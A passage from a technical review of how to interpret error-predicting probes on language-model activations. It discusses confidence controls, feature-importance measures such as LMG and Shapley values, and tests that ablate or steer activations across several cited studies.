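Layer 30 predicts errors better than layer 12, but only because it is nearly a copy of confidence (0.57 − 0.95 × 0.60 = 0). Adding a confidence input reduces layer 30's share of the coefficient mass from 63% to zero and hardly changes layer 12's coefficient. Removing confidence from the label alone isn't quite enough, as the last row shows, because layer 30 then becomes a suppressor, with a small negative weight that cancels the confidence in layer 12.

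### How much confidence explains

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured how much of a probe's signal remains after this kind of control. Carmichael first used a linear regression to predict the loss on each token of Wikipedia text from MSP and the activation norm (the length of the state vector). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. Each token is labeled 1 if its loss is higher than the regression predicted, and a linear probe learns this label from one layer's state. The probe's score is the rank correlation between its output and the loss, with and without controls.

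In GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, controlling for MSP and activation norm lowered the correlation from 0.549 to 0.282. Nearly all of the drop came from MSP, since controlling for the norm alone left 0.532. Across 13 models in six families, the two controls removed 57.7% of the correlation on average. The paper's main text gives slightly different figures of 0.514 and 0.289 for GPT-2 and 60.3% across 14 models.

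The control for MSP still misses part of what the output shows:

| Controls | GPT-2 124M | Qwen2.5-7B | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.549 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
| MSP and norm | 0.282 | 0.240 | 0.107 |
| MSP, norm and entropy | 0.196 | 0.103 | 0.035 |

Entropy measures how widely the output probabilities are spread. If four options have probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, the entropy is 0.69. If the last three instead share the remaining 0.5 equally, the entropy is 1.24. MSP is 0.5 in both cases. For Qwen2.5-7B, adding entropy as a control brings the total reduction to 84%. A researcher who controlled only for MSP would have attributed much of that signal to something hidden inside the network.

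Some of the reduction comes from using loss as the target, because the loss is exactly −ln(MSP) whenever the model's top token is correct. No such formula links confidence to a label that marks answers right or wrong, so the 57.7% figure is a poor estimate of how much confidence would explain in an error probe.

Carmichael also applied a stricter control, a small neural network that predicts the loss from the last layer's state. Controlling for its predictions as well reduced the correlation from 0.290 to 0.099 at GPT-2's best layer, and from 0.290 to 0.174 in the largest GPT-2 model. The middle layers of these models thus contain some information about loss that this network couldn't recover from the last layer.

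### Which layers keep a signal

In nine of the 13 models Carmichael compared across families, the best layer after controlling for MSP and norm was 53% to 81% of the way through the network. The peaks are flat, with the top three layers usually within 0.015 of each other.

Some models had almost no signal left at any depth:

| Model | Layers / attention heads | Best layer, counted from 0 | Partial correlation | After the stricter control |
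|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 / 32 | 13 | 0.286 | 0.120 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 / 24 | 0 | 0.091 | 0.031 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 / 32 | 1 | 0.093 | −0.002 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 / 32 | 22 | 0.313 | 0.156 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 / 16 | 2 | 0.105 | 0.043 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 / 8 | 10 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 / 16 | 17 | 0.106 | 0.003 |

No layer of the two larger Llama models exceeded 0.12, so their highest-scoring layers are not meaningful. Six of the eight Pythia sizes peaked between 0.21 and 0.38 in the middle or later layers, while the other two stayed near 0.10 across all layers.

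Carmichael argues that a model's architecture determines whether training preserves the signal. The Pythia models are a good test because they share their training text, tokenizer and general training recipe. The two flat models each have 24 layers and 16 attention heads (units that gather information from earlier tokens in parallel). Pythia-1B is between them in size but has a different combination of layers and heads, and its signal is clear. A second version of Pythia-1.4B, trained on text without duplicates, was also flat.

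Training checkpoints show that the signal was present early and then weakened. Pythia-1.4B's partial correlation fell from 0.314 after 1,000 training steps to 0.106 at the end, even though its next-token predictions improved greatly. Pythia-1B's fell from 0.303 to 0.246.

The case for architecture is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Carmichael acknowledges that the effect of 24 layers can't be separated from that of 16 heads in the Pythia models. The paper also reports a 1 in 28 probability that the two models with this shape would have the lowest scores by chance. But Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B also share a shape, with 32 layers and 32 heads, so the chance that the two lowest scores belong to either matching pair is 2 in 28, or 7%. Across families, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same width and the same number of layers and heads, yet one has a strong signal and the other almost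 none.

The scores also rose and fell during training. Pythia-1.4B recovered to 0.214 by step 64,000, then fell again, and Pythia-1B dropped to 0.134 at step 16,000, then recovered. Which model counts as flat therefore depends partly on when training stopped.

A low score doesn't prove that the signal is missing. When Carmichael trained a probe for Qwen2.5-7B on C4, a collection of web text, it scored −0.029 on that text. A probe trained on Wikipedia scored 0.191 on the same web text, so the signal was present and the first probe had failed to learn it. More flexible probes and other layers didn't recover a signal in the flat models, which makes a training failure less likely for them, but those tests also used Wikipedia text.

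### Paths without MSP

Whether a layer helps to predict the loss on Wikipedia tokens may say little about whether it helps to predict wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B, which had almost no signal in Carmichael's test, gave one of the largest gains in the experiments of Eusebi and colleagues. On HaluSum, its AURC fell from 42.2 with MSP to 21.8 with a probe that used only the trajectory features, without MSP or any product with it. (Eusebi and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version, but instruction tuning changed the score of Llama 3.2 1B by only 0.001 in Carmichael's test.)

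The probe without MSP beat MSP on 35 of the 45 pairs of model and dataset, including all 18 pairs from HaluSum and HaluDial. Six of the ten losses were on CosmosQA, where MSP ranks the answers well, and the other four were on HellaSwag and MMLU. A score that was just an imperfect copy of MSP would be unlikely to beat it so often, and certainly not by 20 points.

The error signal could still come from the output. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) leaves out the probabilities of the other three options and which letter the model chose. If a model picks A too often, its A answers are wrong more often than its confidence implies, and a feature that varies with the chosen letter can predict those errors. Comparison with a baseline that uses all four probabilities, in order from A to D, would settle this, but Eusebi and colleagues don't report one.

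To compare answers with similar confidence, they sorted the answers into bands by MSP and calculated the AUROC of MSP and of the full probe within each band. Outside the highest band, MSP's AUROC was only about 0.5 to 0.6, which is expected because answers within a band barely differ in confidence. The probe's lead over MSP is therefore less informative than how far its own AUROC is from 0.5. The probe did better than MSP in nearly all bands, with the largest gains at medium and high confidence on every dataset except CosmosQA.

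This is good evidence that the probe does more than reproduce MSP. However, confidence still varies somewhat within each band, and the full probe can use that variation. Entropy and the chosen letter also vary within a band. Running the same test on the trajectory features alone, with narrower bands, would remove the problem of varying confidence but not the variation in entropy and chosen letter.

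Carmichael tested how many errors a probe finds that confidence misses, and the results are much less impressive. The test flags the 20% of cases ranked riskiest by each score and measures the share of all errors that only the probe flags. The paper's abstract reports about one in eight, but a random score would also flag some errors that confidence misses. For GPT-2 on ordinary text, where an "error" is a token with a loss above the median, the probe reached 14.4%, compared with 13.0% expected from a random score.

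The same check is possible for Qwen2.5-7B on medical exam questions. The model got 40% of them wrong, and 13.4% of these errors were flagged by the probe but not by confidence. At a flag rate of 20%, confidence can flag at most half of the errors, and a random score would then add 20% of the other half, or 10%. If confidence did no better than chance, a random score would add 16%. The probe's 13.4% lies between the two, so it isn't clear that the probe beats a random score. This probe was trained only on Wikipedia text, which may explain much of the difference from the results of Eusebi and colleagues, who trained a probe for each dataset.

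### Topic, length, format and kind of error

Besides output confidence, a probe trained to predict error can pick up other properties that correlate with error, such as a question's topic. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 law questions wrong and 10 of 100 geography questions wrong. A score based only on topic would have an AUROC of 0.70 across the whole test, although it couldn't separate wrong law answers from right ones. The coefficients of such a probe would show which layers represent the topic. Calculating the AUROC within each topic reveals the problem, because this score would get 0.5 in both. Giving the probe a separate input for each topic reduces the weight that layer features get for encoding the topic.

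Prompt length can have a similar effect on a dataset like HaluSum. If models make more mistakes on long documents, any feature that changes with length will predict errors. The prompt's token count should therefore be one of the controls, preferably on a logarithmic scale so that a few very long documents don't dominate.

Eusebi and colleagues use one prompt format for every question, with four options labeled A to D. This prevents differences in format from being mistaken for errors, but it also means that their late-layer coefficients may describe how the model chooses a letter. Asking each question several times with the options in a different order would help test this. A feature that predicts errors only when the right answer is D has more to do with the letter than with the question.

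Goel and colleagues built each arithmetic chain in two versions, one clean and one with a planted wrong result. The two prompts differ only in that result, so a probe can't succeed by recognising hard problems. To check that the probe hadn't memorised particular problems, they also kept all versions of a problem together in either the training or the test data, which changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. Output confidence doesn't explain the probes' success either. The best of six uncertainty measures scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model, far below the probes.

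The kind of error is harder to control. A probe might learn that a strange unit or a number ten times too large means trouble, and have no more general sense of an error. Goel and colleagues planted five kinds of error, trained each probe on four of them and tested it on the fifth:

| Kind of error left out of training | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result too large by one | 0.961 | 0.916 | 0.992 | 0.920 |
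| Wrong operation, such as adding instead of multiplying | 0.991 | 0.930 | 1.00 | 0.999 |
| Average over all five kinds | 0.989 | 0.968 | 0.996 | 0.984 |

The table has one column for Qwen3-4B because its results with and without reasoning mode are identical. The probes scored 1.00 on wrong units and tenfold errors in every model. Off-by-one results, the hardest case, look ordinary, so the scores on them are the best evidence that the probes detect more than odd-looking numbers.

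The layer results are less convincing. At the last token of the prompt, the AUROC was 0.50 before the first layer and rose by about 0.4 after it. Goel and colleagues conclude that the signal comes from computation rather than the tokens themselves. But when they averaged over all tokens, the AUROC was about 0.91 before the first layer, where the vectors only identify the tokens. The probe can therefore get much of the signal from the wrong number itself, and the jump at the last token may largely reflect attention copying this information there.

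The best layer for the last token was 11 of 28 for Llama-3.2-3B, 15 of 32 for Llama-3.1-8B, 22 of 36 for Qwen2.5-3B and 23 of 36 for Qwen3-4B without reasoning. In the run that kept versions of a problem together, the best layer moved to 26 for Qwen2.5-3B and 20 for Qwen3-4B, but these shifts mean little because the scores are so close to 1.

Researchers could run a similar test on error probes for real mistakes. They could sort wrong answers into types, such as gaps in knowledge, misread questions and calculation slips, then leave one type at a time out of the training data and compare the coefficients as well as the AUROC. If the weight on late update size disappeared whenever calculation slips were left out, the coefficients would reflect those slips rather than errors in general. The labels must mark wrong answers, because detecting planted errors didn't predict wrong answers.

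### Controls to fit first

Before reading layer coefficients, a researcher should fit a logistic regression on features available without looking inside the network. For a multiple-choice test, these controls include confidence, entropy, the chosen letter, the prompt length and the topic. The researcher should then add the layer features. If they don't lower the AURC on new questions, their coefficients give no evidence of an error signal beyond the controls.

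The form in which a probe receives confidence can affect the weights on its other features. If a model's confidence matches its accuracy, its log-odds of error are ln((1 − MSP) / MSP), which fall by 2.40 when MSP rises from 0.90 to 0.99 but by only 0.36 when it rises from 0.50 to 0.59. A linear probe can't fit this curve with plain MSP alone, so it may give weight to late-layer features that help fit the rest. Using the log-odds as the input avoids this.

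The controls should also be exempt from the penalty. An elastic net shrinks the coefficient on confidence along with all the others, and late features that correlate with confidence can then absorb some of its effect. The probe of Eusebi and colleagues has this weakness because MSP enters only through products with the features, all under the same penalty. Refitting it with an unpenalised confidence input would show how much of the weight on late features remains on HaluSum. Most of it may remain, because MSP adds little to the trajectory features on that dataset.

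### When the control removes the error signal

Controlling for output confidence can hide the contribution of a layer that affects confidence. Suppose an input from layer 14 is high when the model recalls two conflicting facts, and that this conflict makes the model less confident. The input correlates at 0.80 with 1 − MSP (maximum softmax probability) and at 0.48 with error. If 1 − MSP correlates at 0.60 with error, the partial correlation between the input and error, controlling for 1 − MSP, is zero, because 0.48 − 0.80 × 0.60 = 0. A linear probe that also included 1 − MSP would give the layer 14 input no weight, even though the conflict in that layer lowered the model's confidence.

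On CosmosQA with Qwen2.5-14B, the trajectory features alone rank the answers almost as well as maximum softmax probability (MSP), but adding them to MSP helps only slightly. This suggests that most of their information about errors is already in MSP. Small coefficients after controlling for MSP therefore wouldn't mean that the layers carry no information about errors.

Controlling for confidence can also create a signal. For example, familiar wording might make a model more confident without affecting whether it is right. Among answers with equal confidence, those with familiar wording would then be wrong more often, because less of their confidence comes from knowledge. If wording has a correlation of 0.5 with MSP and none with error, and MSP has a correlation of −0.5 with error, the partial correlation between wording and error is 0.25 / 0.75, or 0.33. A layer that represents only wording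 would therefore get a positive coefficient.

It therefore helps to fit the probe with and without the controls and compare the two maps. Weight that appears only without the controls belongs to features that overlap with confidence. The comparison can't show whether a layer helped produce that confidence, like layer 14 here, or is merely close to the output, like layer 30 in the first example. Both layers have a partial correlation of zero, so telling them apart requires changing the activations.

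## Testing an attribution by removing features and changing activations

Removing a feature family and refitting the probe tests whether the family helps predict error, while changing the activations tests whether the language model uses the signal. Eusebi and colleagues don't report removing a feature family, so the shares they give for each family are based only on the coefficients.

### Three measures of a family's importance

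A family's importance can mean at least three things:

- **Accuracy alone:** how well a probe does with only this family.
- **Loss when dropped:** how much worse the probe gets after a refit without this family.
- **Average gain:** how much the family improves the probe when one adds the families one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

The average gain is the family's Shapley value, a concept from game theory. When the gain is measured in a linear regression's R² (the share of the target's variance that the regression explains), statisticians call this average LMG, after Lindeman, Merenda and Gold.

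The three can disagree badly when families overlap. Suppose each family consists of one standardised input. The endpoint and efficiency inputs each have a correlation of 0.6 with error and correlate with each other at 0.95. The update-size input has a correlation of only 0.2 with error and none with the other two. A linear regression on all three has an R² of 0.409, which divides like this:

| | R² alone | R² lost when dropped | Average gain (LMG) | Share of total |
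|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | 0.360 | 0.009 | 0.185 | 45% |
| Efficiency | 0.360 | 0.009 | 0.185 | 45% |
| Update size | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 10% |

Update size is over four times as important as endpoint or efficiency when importance is measured by the loss from dropping one feature, though it is by far the weakest predictor of the three. Dropping only endpoint or only efficiency causes almost no loss because each can replace the other, but dropping both causes a loss of 0.369, or 90% of the total.

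A suppressor, by contrast, predicts little on its own but improves the joint probe. In the earlier illustration with layers 8 and 24, layer 8 has an AUROC of 0.50 alone, but dropping it lowers the joint probe's AUROC from 0.92 to 0.74. Its gain, averaged over adding it first and adding it second, is therefore 0.09, compared with 0.33 for layer 24.

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, give a formula that links the loss to the coefficient. In a linear regression, dropping an input costs

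(coefficient)² × (variance of the input that the other inputs can't predict)

The endpoint input has a coefficient of 0.31, and the other inputs leave 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975 of its variance unpredicted, so the loss is 0.095 × 0.0975, or 0.009. An input with a large coefficient can therefore produce a tiny loss when removed. Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend dividing the loss by the unpredicted variance, which corrects for some of the overlap. That may help with complicated models, but in a linear model it just returns the squared coefficient, which the test was meant to check.

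They are also sceptical of Shapley values, because exact copies of an input all get the same value, even if the outcome depends on only one. In a language model, if an error signal arises at layer 12 and persists to layer 20, all nine layers would get credit. These values can therefore show how much a group of layers contributes to prediction, but not where the signal began.

For Shapley values, the number of probes to fit doubles with each added group of features. Four groups need only 15 probes, but a few hundred separate features would need more than any computer could fit. Verdinelli and Wasserman note that even sampling the combinations can take thousands of refits. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) uses Shapley values only as a benchmark in its simulations, partly for this reason.

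Setting the endpoint coefficient to zero without refitting the others lowers R² by 0.095, compared with 0.009 when the probe is refitted without the endpoint input. The larger drop measures how much this particular fit relies on that input, not how much information would be missing without it.

The test also needs data that was not used to find the directions being removed. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, removing three directions out of 4,096 dimensions lowered the accuracy of classifying medical failures from 51.4% to 25.8%, while removing random directions had no effect. When separate parts of the data were used to find the directions and to test their removal, accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, so the larger drop was not proof that the classifier needed those three directions.

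The copies of MSP in Eusebi and colleagues' probe would also distort the test, because any feature family alone could rank the answers about as well as MSP does, even if its geometry were useless. A fair test would measure what each family adds to a separate confidence input.

### Position and motion in a safety probe

Sim and Park (2026) ran a family ablation on similar features in *Geometry-Lite*, which predicts whether a prompt is unsafe rather than whether an answer is wrong. They used nine instruction-tuned models with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters and seven safety benchmarks.

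At each layer, the method reduces the state at the last prompt token to a margin, a number that is positive on the safe side of a boundary and negative on the unsafe side. It computes the margin in three ways: from the distances to the average safe and average unsafe prompts, from the distances to the nearest safe and unsafe training prompts, and from a linear classifier. This gives three curves of margin against depth, each summarised by 13 numbers, for 39 features in total.

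Seven of the 13 describe the margin's level, such as its final value or the fraction of layers on the unsafe side. Two measure layer-to-layer change, namely the total movement towards the unsafe side over all layers and over the last third. The other four describe the curve's shape, such as where it first crosses the boundary. A logistic regression on these features had the following AUROCs:

| Features | Number | All seven benchmarks in training | Three hardest benchmarks, each left out of training |
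|---|---|---|---|
| Level only | 21 | 0.954 | 0.821 |
| Change only | 6 | 0.900 | 0.781 |
| Shape only | 12 | 0.851 | 0.690 |
| Level and change | 27 | 0.955 | 0.823 |
| All | 39 | 0.955 | 0.821 |

Change features do well alone but improve the score by only 0.001 when added to level features, much like the overlapping families in the worked example. Across 23,481 predictions, the full probe corrected only 108 of the level-only probe's mistakes and introduced 62 new ones.

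Sim and Park conclude that the evidence is "not primarily a layer-to-layer motion signal". Their ablation supports the narrower claim that change adds little once the probe has level. They don't report a probe with change and shape but no level, so the loss from dropping level is unknown, though it is probably no more than about 0.055 because change alone reaches 0.900. The average gains are unknown for the same reason. The groups also overlap by definition, because one level feature is the average change per layer, which depends only on the first and last margins.

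A probe that used only the distances to the average safe and unsafe prompts did surprisingly well on unfamiliar data. Its AUROC on the three hardest benchmarks was 0.837, against 0.821 for the full probe, though on the ordinary test it was far behind, at 0.883 against 0.955. The linear classifiers separated the training prompts much more sharply than the class averages did, but kept only 31% of that separation on the hard benchmarks, while the class averages kept 95% of theirs.

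This advantage may come mostly from one benchmark. Sim and Park also tested a probe that projects each layer onto the difference between the class means. On ToxicChat, it scored 0.078 higher than a similar probe built from linear classifiers. It scored 0.006 higher on PKU-SafeRLHF, but 0.034 lower on BeaverTails.

For error probes, the ablation suggests that motion features may get much of their accuracy from a signal that one could measure more directly. None of the eleven features of Eusebi and colleagues measures which side of an error boundary the state is on. Adding one margin per layer that measures this, then refitting the probe, would show how much the motion features still contribute and how much of their coefficient mass remains.

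Despite this result, motion may still help predict errors. A prompt's harmful topic is present from the start and may stay visible at most layers, whereas an error may develop partway through the layers. Geometry-Lite's change features also measure only changes in the margin, so they miss updates parallel to a linear boundary, which leave the margin unchanged. Features such as the orthogonal mass fraction could detect those updates.

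Sim and Park's own comparison supports this caution. They trained a recurrent network on the full vectors of change between layers, and it scored 0.945 on the ordinary test. When each of the seven benchmarks was left out in turn, the network averaged 0.897, compared with 0.898 for Geometry-Lite. The full change vectors therefore predict almost as well as the margin features, though the network might also recover the position by adding up the changes.

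### Sharing the credit among five predictors

De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) applied an LMG decomposition to answer correctness in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. They gave 13 models the same sums in numerals and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87.4% with numerals, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

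Their main predictor measures how strongly a problem in words engages the units that the model uses for numerals. To find those units, they pair each problem with a sign-flipped version, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22, and record the model's answer to both. For each MLP unit, they then estimate how much its activation contributes to the preference for one answer over the other:

attribution = (activation on the original − activation on the flipped version) × (gradient of the preference)

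The 1% of units with the highest average attribution on numeral problems form the "numeric circuit". A problem's circuit loading is the sum of its attributions over those units.

For Llama-3.1-8B, de Varda and colleagues entered five predictors of correctness into a linear regression: circuit loading, a probe on the residual stream, a probe on the MLP activations, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, and the entropy of the next token. The LMG shares of the two strongest, as percentages of the variance in correctness, were these:

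| | English | Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit loading | 11.0% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Entropy | 11.9% | 20.4% | 11.1% |

A chart gives the shares of the other three. Neither probe had a larger share than circuit loading in any language.

Both probes predicted correctness well on the numeral problems they were trained on, with cross-validated AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.92. De Varda and colleagues applied them to the word problems without retraining, so their share there doesn't mean that probes are poor predictors of correctness. A probe trained on English problems could well have had a larger share.

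LMG also splits the credit between similar predictors. Both probes read layer 25, so if they contain the same information, each gets about half of what it would get without the other. In the worked example, deleting the efficiency input would raise the endpoint's share of the variance from 0.185 to 0.360. An LMG share therefore depends on which other predictors are included, and a researcher can shrink one predictor's share by adding another like it. But circuit loading stayed statistically significant in all three languages when the regression included the other four predictors, so it adds information that they don't.

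Attribution scores only approximate the effect of changing a unit, so de Varda and colleagues also tested the effect directly. While a model read the flipped problem, they replaced the circuit's activations at the last token with those from the original problem and measured how much of the original preference returned. The model was more likely to have solved a problem when more of the preference returned. This correlation was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and language, significant in 32, and larger than for random units.

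The circuit thus affects the answers. But the patch restores the model's original answer, whether right or wrong, so this result doesn't show that engaging the circuit more strongly would correct a wrong answer.

### Encoded and used information

After their probing experiments, Antverg and Belinkov tested which neurons (their name for single dimensions) the text encoder uses by changing the top neurons in each ranking for English, Spanish and French.

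They compared three rankings of neurons. The first used the weights of a linear probe. The second used a Gaussian probe, which models each class as a bell curve and picks neurons one at a time by how much they improve its performance. The third used the difference between the class means, which requires no probe.

To change a word's gender, for example, they moved each selected neuron from the average for masculine words towards the average for feminine words:

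new value = old value + factor × (feminine average − masculine average)

The factor was 8 for the top neuron and fell towards zero for lower-ranked neurons. The change succeeded if the model predicted the same word with a different grammatical value, such as "made" instead of "makes" for tense. Predicting "prepared" didn't count, because it is a different word.

This table gives the success rate at the point where changing more neurons stopped helping, with the number of neurons in brackets:

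| Attribute | Layer | Linear probe | Gaussian probe | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 2 | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| | 7 | 37% (50) | 34% (70) | 34% (30) |
| | 12 | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 2 | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
| | 7 | 26% (50) | 20% (40) | 25% (30) |
| | 12 | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 2 | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
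| | 7 | 29% (50) | 31% (50) | 33% (30) |
| | 12 | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

The Gaussian ranking had been the best for probing with a few neurons, but it had the lowest success rate, or tied for the lowest, in eight of these nine cases. The difference in means had been mediocre for probing, but it found neurons that the model used. Its main advantage over the linear probe was that it needed fewer neurons in eight cases and the same number in the ninth. Its success rate was higher than the probe's in only five cases.

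The design also favours the ranking that puts neurons with the largest differences between class means first. The intervention moves each neuron in proportion to that difference, so this ranking causes the largest changes almost by construction. A fairer comparison would give every ranking the same total amount of change. In a second encoder, XLM-R, the linear probe's ranking did about as well.

The result can depend on how one changes the neurons. For Spanish gender at layer 2, shifting the activations of the 50 neurons ranked highest by difference in means made 49% of the predicted words wrong, including the 37% that changed only in gender. Setting the same neurons to zero made only 1% wrong and never changed just the gender. A researcher who had only set them to zero would have concluded that the encoder doesn't use them.

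### Steering along an error direction

If the model uses the signal that an error probe detects, pushing the activations towards "correct" might fix some answers. Cho and colleagues tested this by adding the probe's weight vector to the activations of one layer while Qwen2-7B answered 617 TruthfulQA questions. The error rate was 56% without steering, 52% with the strongest push towards "correct" and 61% with the strongest push the other way. Random and orthogonal directions changed the error rate by less than one point. Across six models, the difference in error rate between the strongest pushes in each direction ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points.

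They also erased the direction and found that detection fell to chance. They call the direction necessary, but the result shows this only for the detector. Testing whether it is also necessary for the model would require measuring the model's answers after the erasure.

Most other attempts to steer with an error direction have failed. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 million parameters to solve a number puzzle by writing out its search, including the dead ends. By the end of the search, a linear probe could predict with an AUROC of about 0.94 whether the answer would be correct. Steering along the difference between class means corrected 5 of 256 answers and made 4 correct answers wrong. Steering with probe weights at all 22 attention heads corrected 3 and made 7 wrong.

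Even a vector optimised to make correct answers more likely corrected only 5 answers and made 3 correct ones wrong. The interventions did change how long the model searched and how often it backtracked, so they weren't simply too weak.

In Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, a probe on Qwen2.5-3B detected wrong solutions to mathematics problems with an AUROC of 0.95. They then subtracted the error direction during generation:

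new state = state − α × (component of the state along the error direction)

An α of 1 removes the component, and an α of 2 reverses it. Accuracy rose from 53% to at most 56%, but fell to 47% at α = 8. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose from 60% to at most 64%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal".

That conclusion seems too strong for this evidence. They fitted the probe to only 100 problems, so the direction is uncertain, and they report no comparison with random directions. On problems that the 7B model solved only some of the time, subtracting the direction raised accuracy from 33% to 47%. Those percentages would fit 5 and 7 correct answers out of 15, and 15 answers would be too few to show whether subtracting the direction works.

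Erasing a direction can show that a model uses it even when steering doesn't improve accuracy. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* tested 29 ways of steering Llama-3.1-8B on 1,273 medical questions, and none improved accuracy. But erasing the linear signal for one type of failure lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while ten random erasures raised it by 0.3 points on average. The model therefore seems to use something in that direction. The direction overlapped heavily with the general difference between right and wrong answers, and steering along this shared part lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. The activations needed for the task are probably hard to separate from those that indicate failure.

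Error directions may also steer badly for a simpler reason. A push towards "correct" is the same for every question, but one answer needs to change from B to A and another from C to D. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) steered a small vision-language model along a direction related to the content of the answer, the number of objects in an image. Accuracy improved on all four synthetic datasets until the push became too strong. Errors on TruthfulQA often repeat popular misconceptions, so a single push might help there for a similar reason, but this is a guess.

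Smaller tests also gave negative results. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tested seven ways of choosing a correctness direction, and none consistently changed success. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), steering along a probe's direction for error propagation had no more effect than steering along a random direction.

The trajectory features of Eusebi and colleagues are harder still to test, because they aren't directions. To test late update size on HaluSum, one could shrink a late MLP update by 20% and see whether the model makes fewer errors, with the same change at other layers as a control. But shrinking an update at any layer would also change several other features, including the endpoint and the average update length. Later layers would receive different inputs and make different updates. A fall in errors would show that the update's size affects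 the answers, but it wouldn't confirm the coefficient, which applies when all other features stay fixed.

### The order of the tests

The tests on predictions come first because they are cheap and may make an intervention unnecessary:

1. Compare the full probe with the controls for confidence, topic and format, and stop if it does no better.
2. Add each family to the controls by itself. Then drop each family from the full probe and refit.
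3. If several families do well alone but lose little when dropped, drop them together and calculate their average gains.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on another split of the data and on a dataset left out of training. A family that matters only on the original dataset may reflect its topics or format.
5. Change the activations, using random changes of the same size as a control, and measure the model's answers.

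The results of step 2 have these meanings:

| Gain alone | Loss when dropped | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | The family has information that the others lack. |
| Large | Small | Other families have the same information, so the coefficients can't settle which one matters. |
| Small | Large | The family corrects other features or works only in combination with them. Activation patterns can help tell which. |
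| Small | Small | The family hardly matters for prediction, however large its coefficients are. |

Where the feature corresponds to a direction, step 5 should include both erasing and steering:

| Erasing the direction | Steering towards "correct" | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Hurts accuracy more than random erasures | Improves accuracy more than random directions | The model uses the direction, and changing it can correct some errors. |
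| Hurts accuracy more than random erasures | No improvement | The model uses the direction, but perhaps for more than correctness. |
| No effect | Improves accuracy more than random directions | The direction can influence answers, but the model doesn't depend on it. |
| No effect | No improvement | There is no evidence of use. |

The last row is the easiest to overinterpret. The model may have another copy of the signal elsewhere, or the intervention may be the wrong kind. Antverg and Belinkov, for example, found neurons that had a large effect when they shifted their values but not when they set them to zero. Before concluding that the model does not use a signal, a researcher should show that the same method works on a direction with a known effect. The medical study did this with a direction for refusing requests, and the steering worked.
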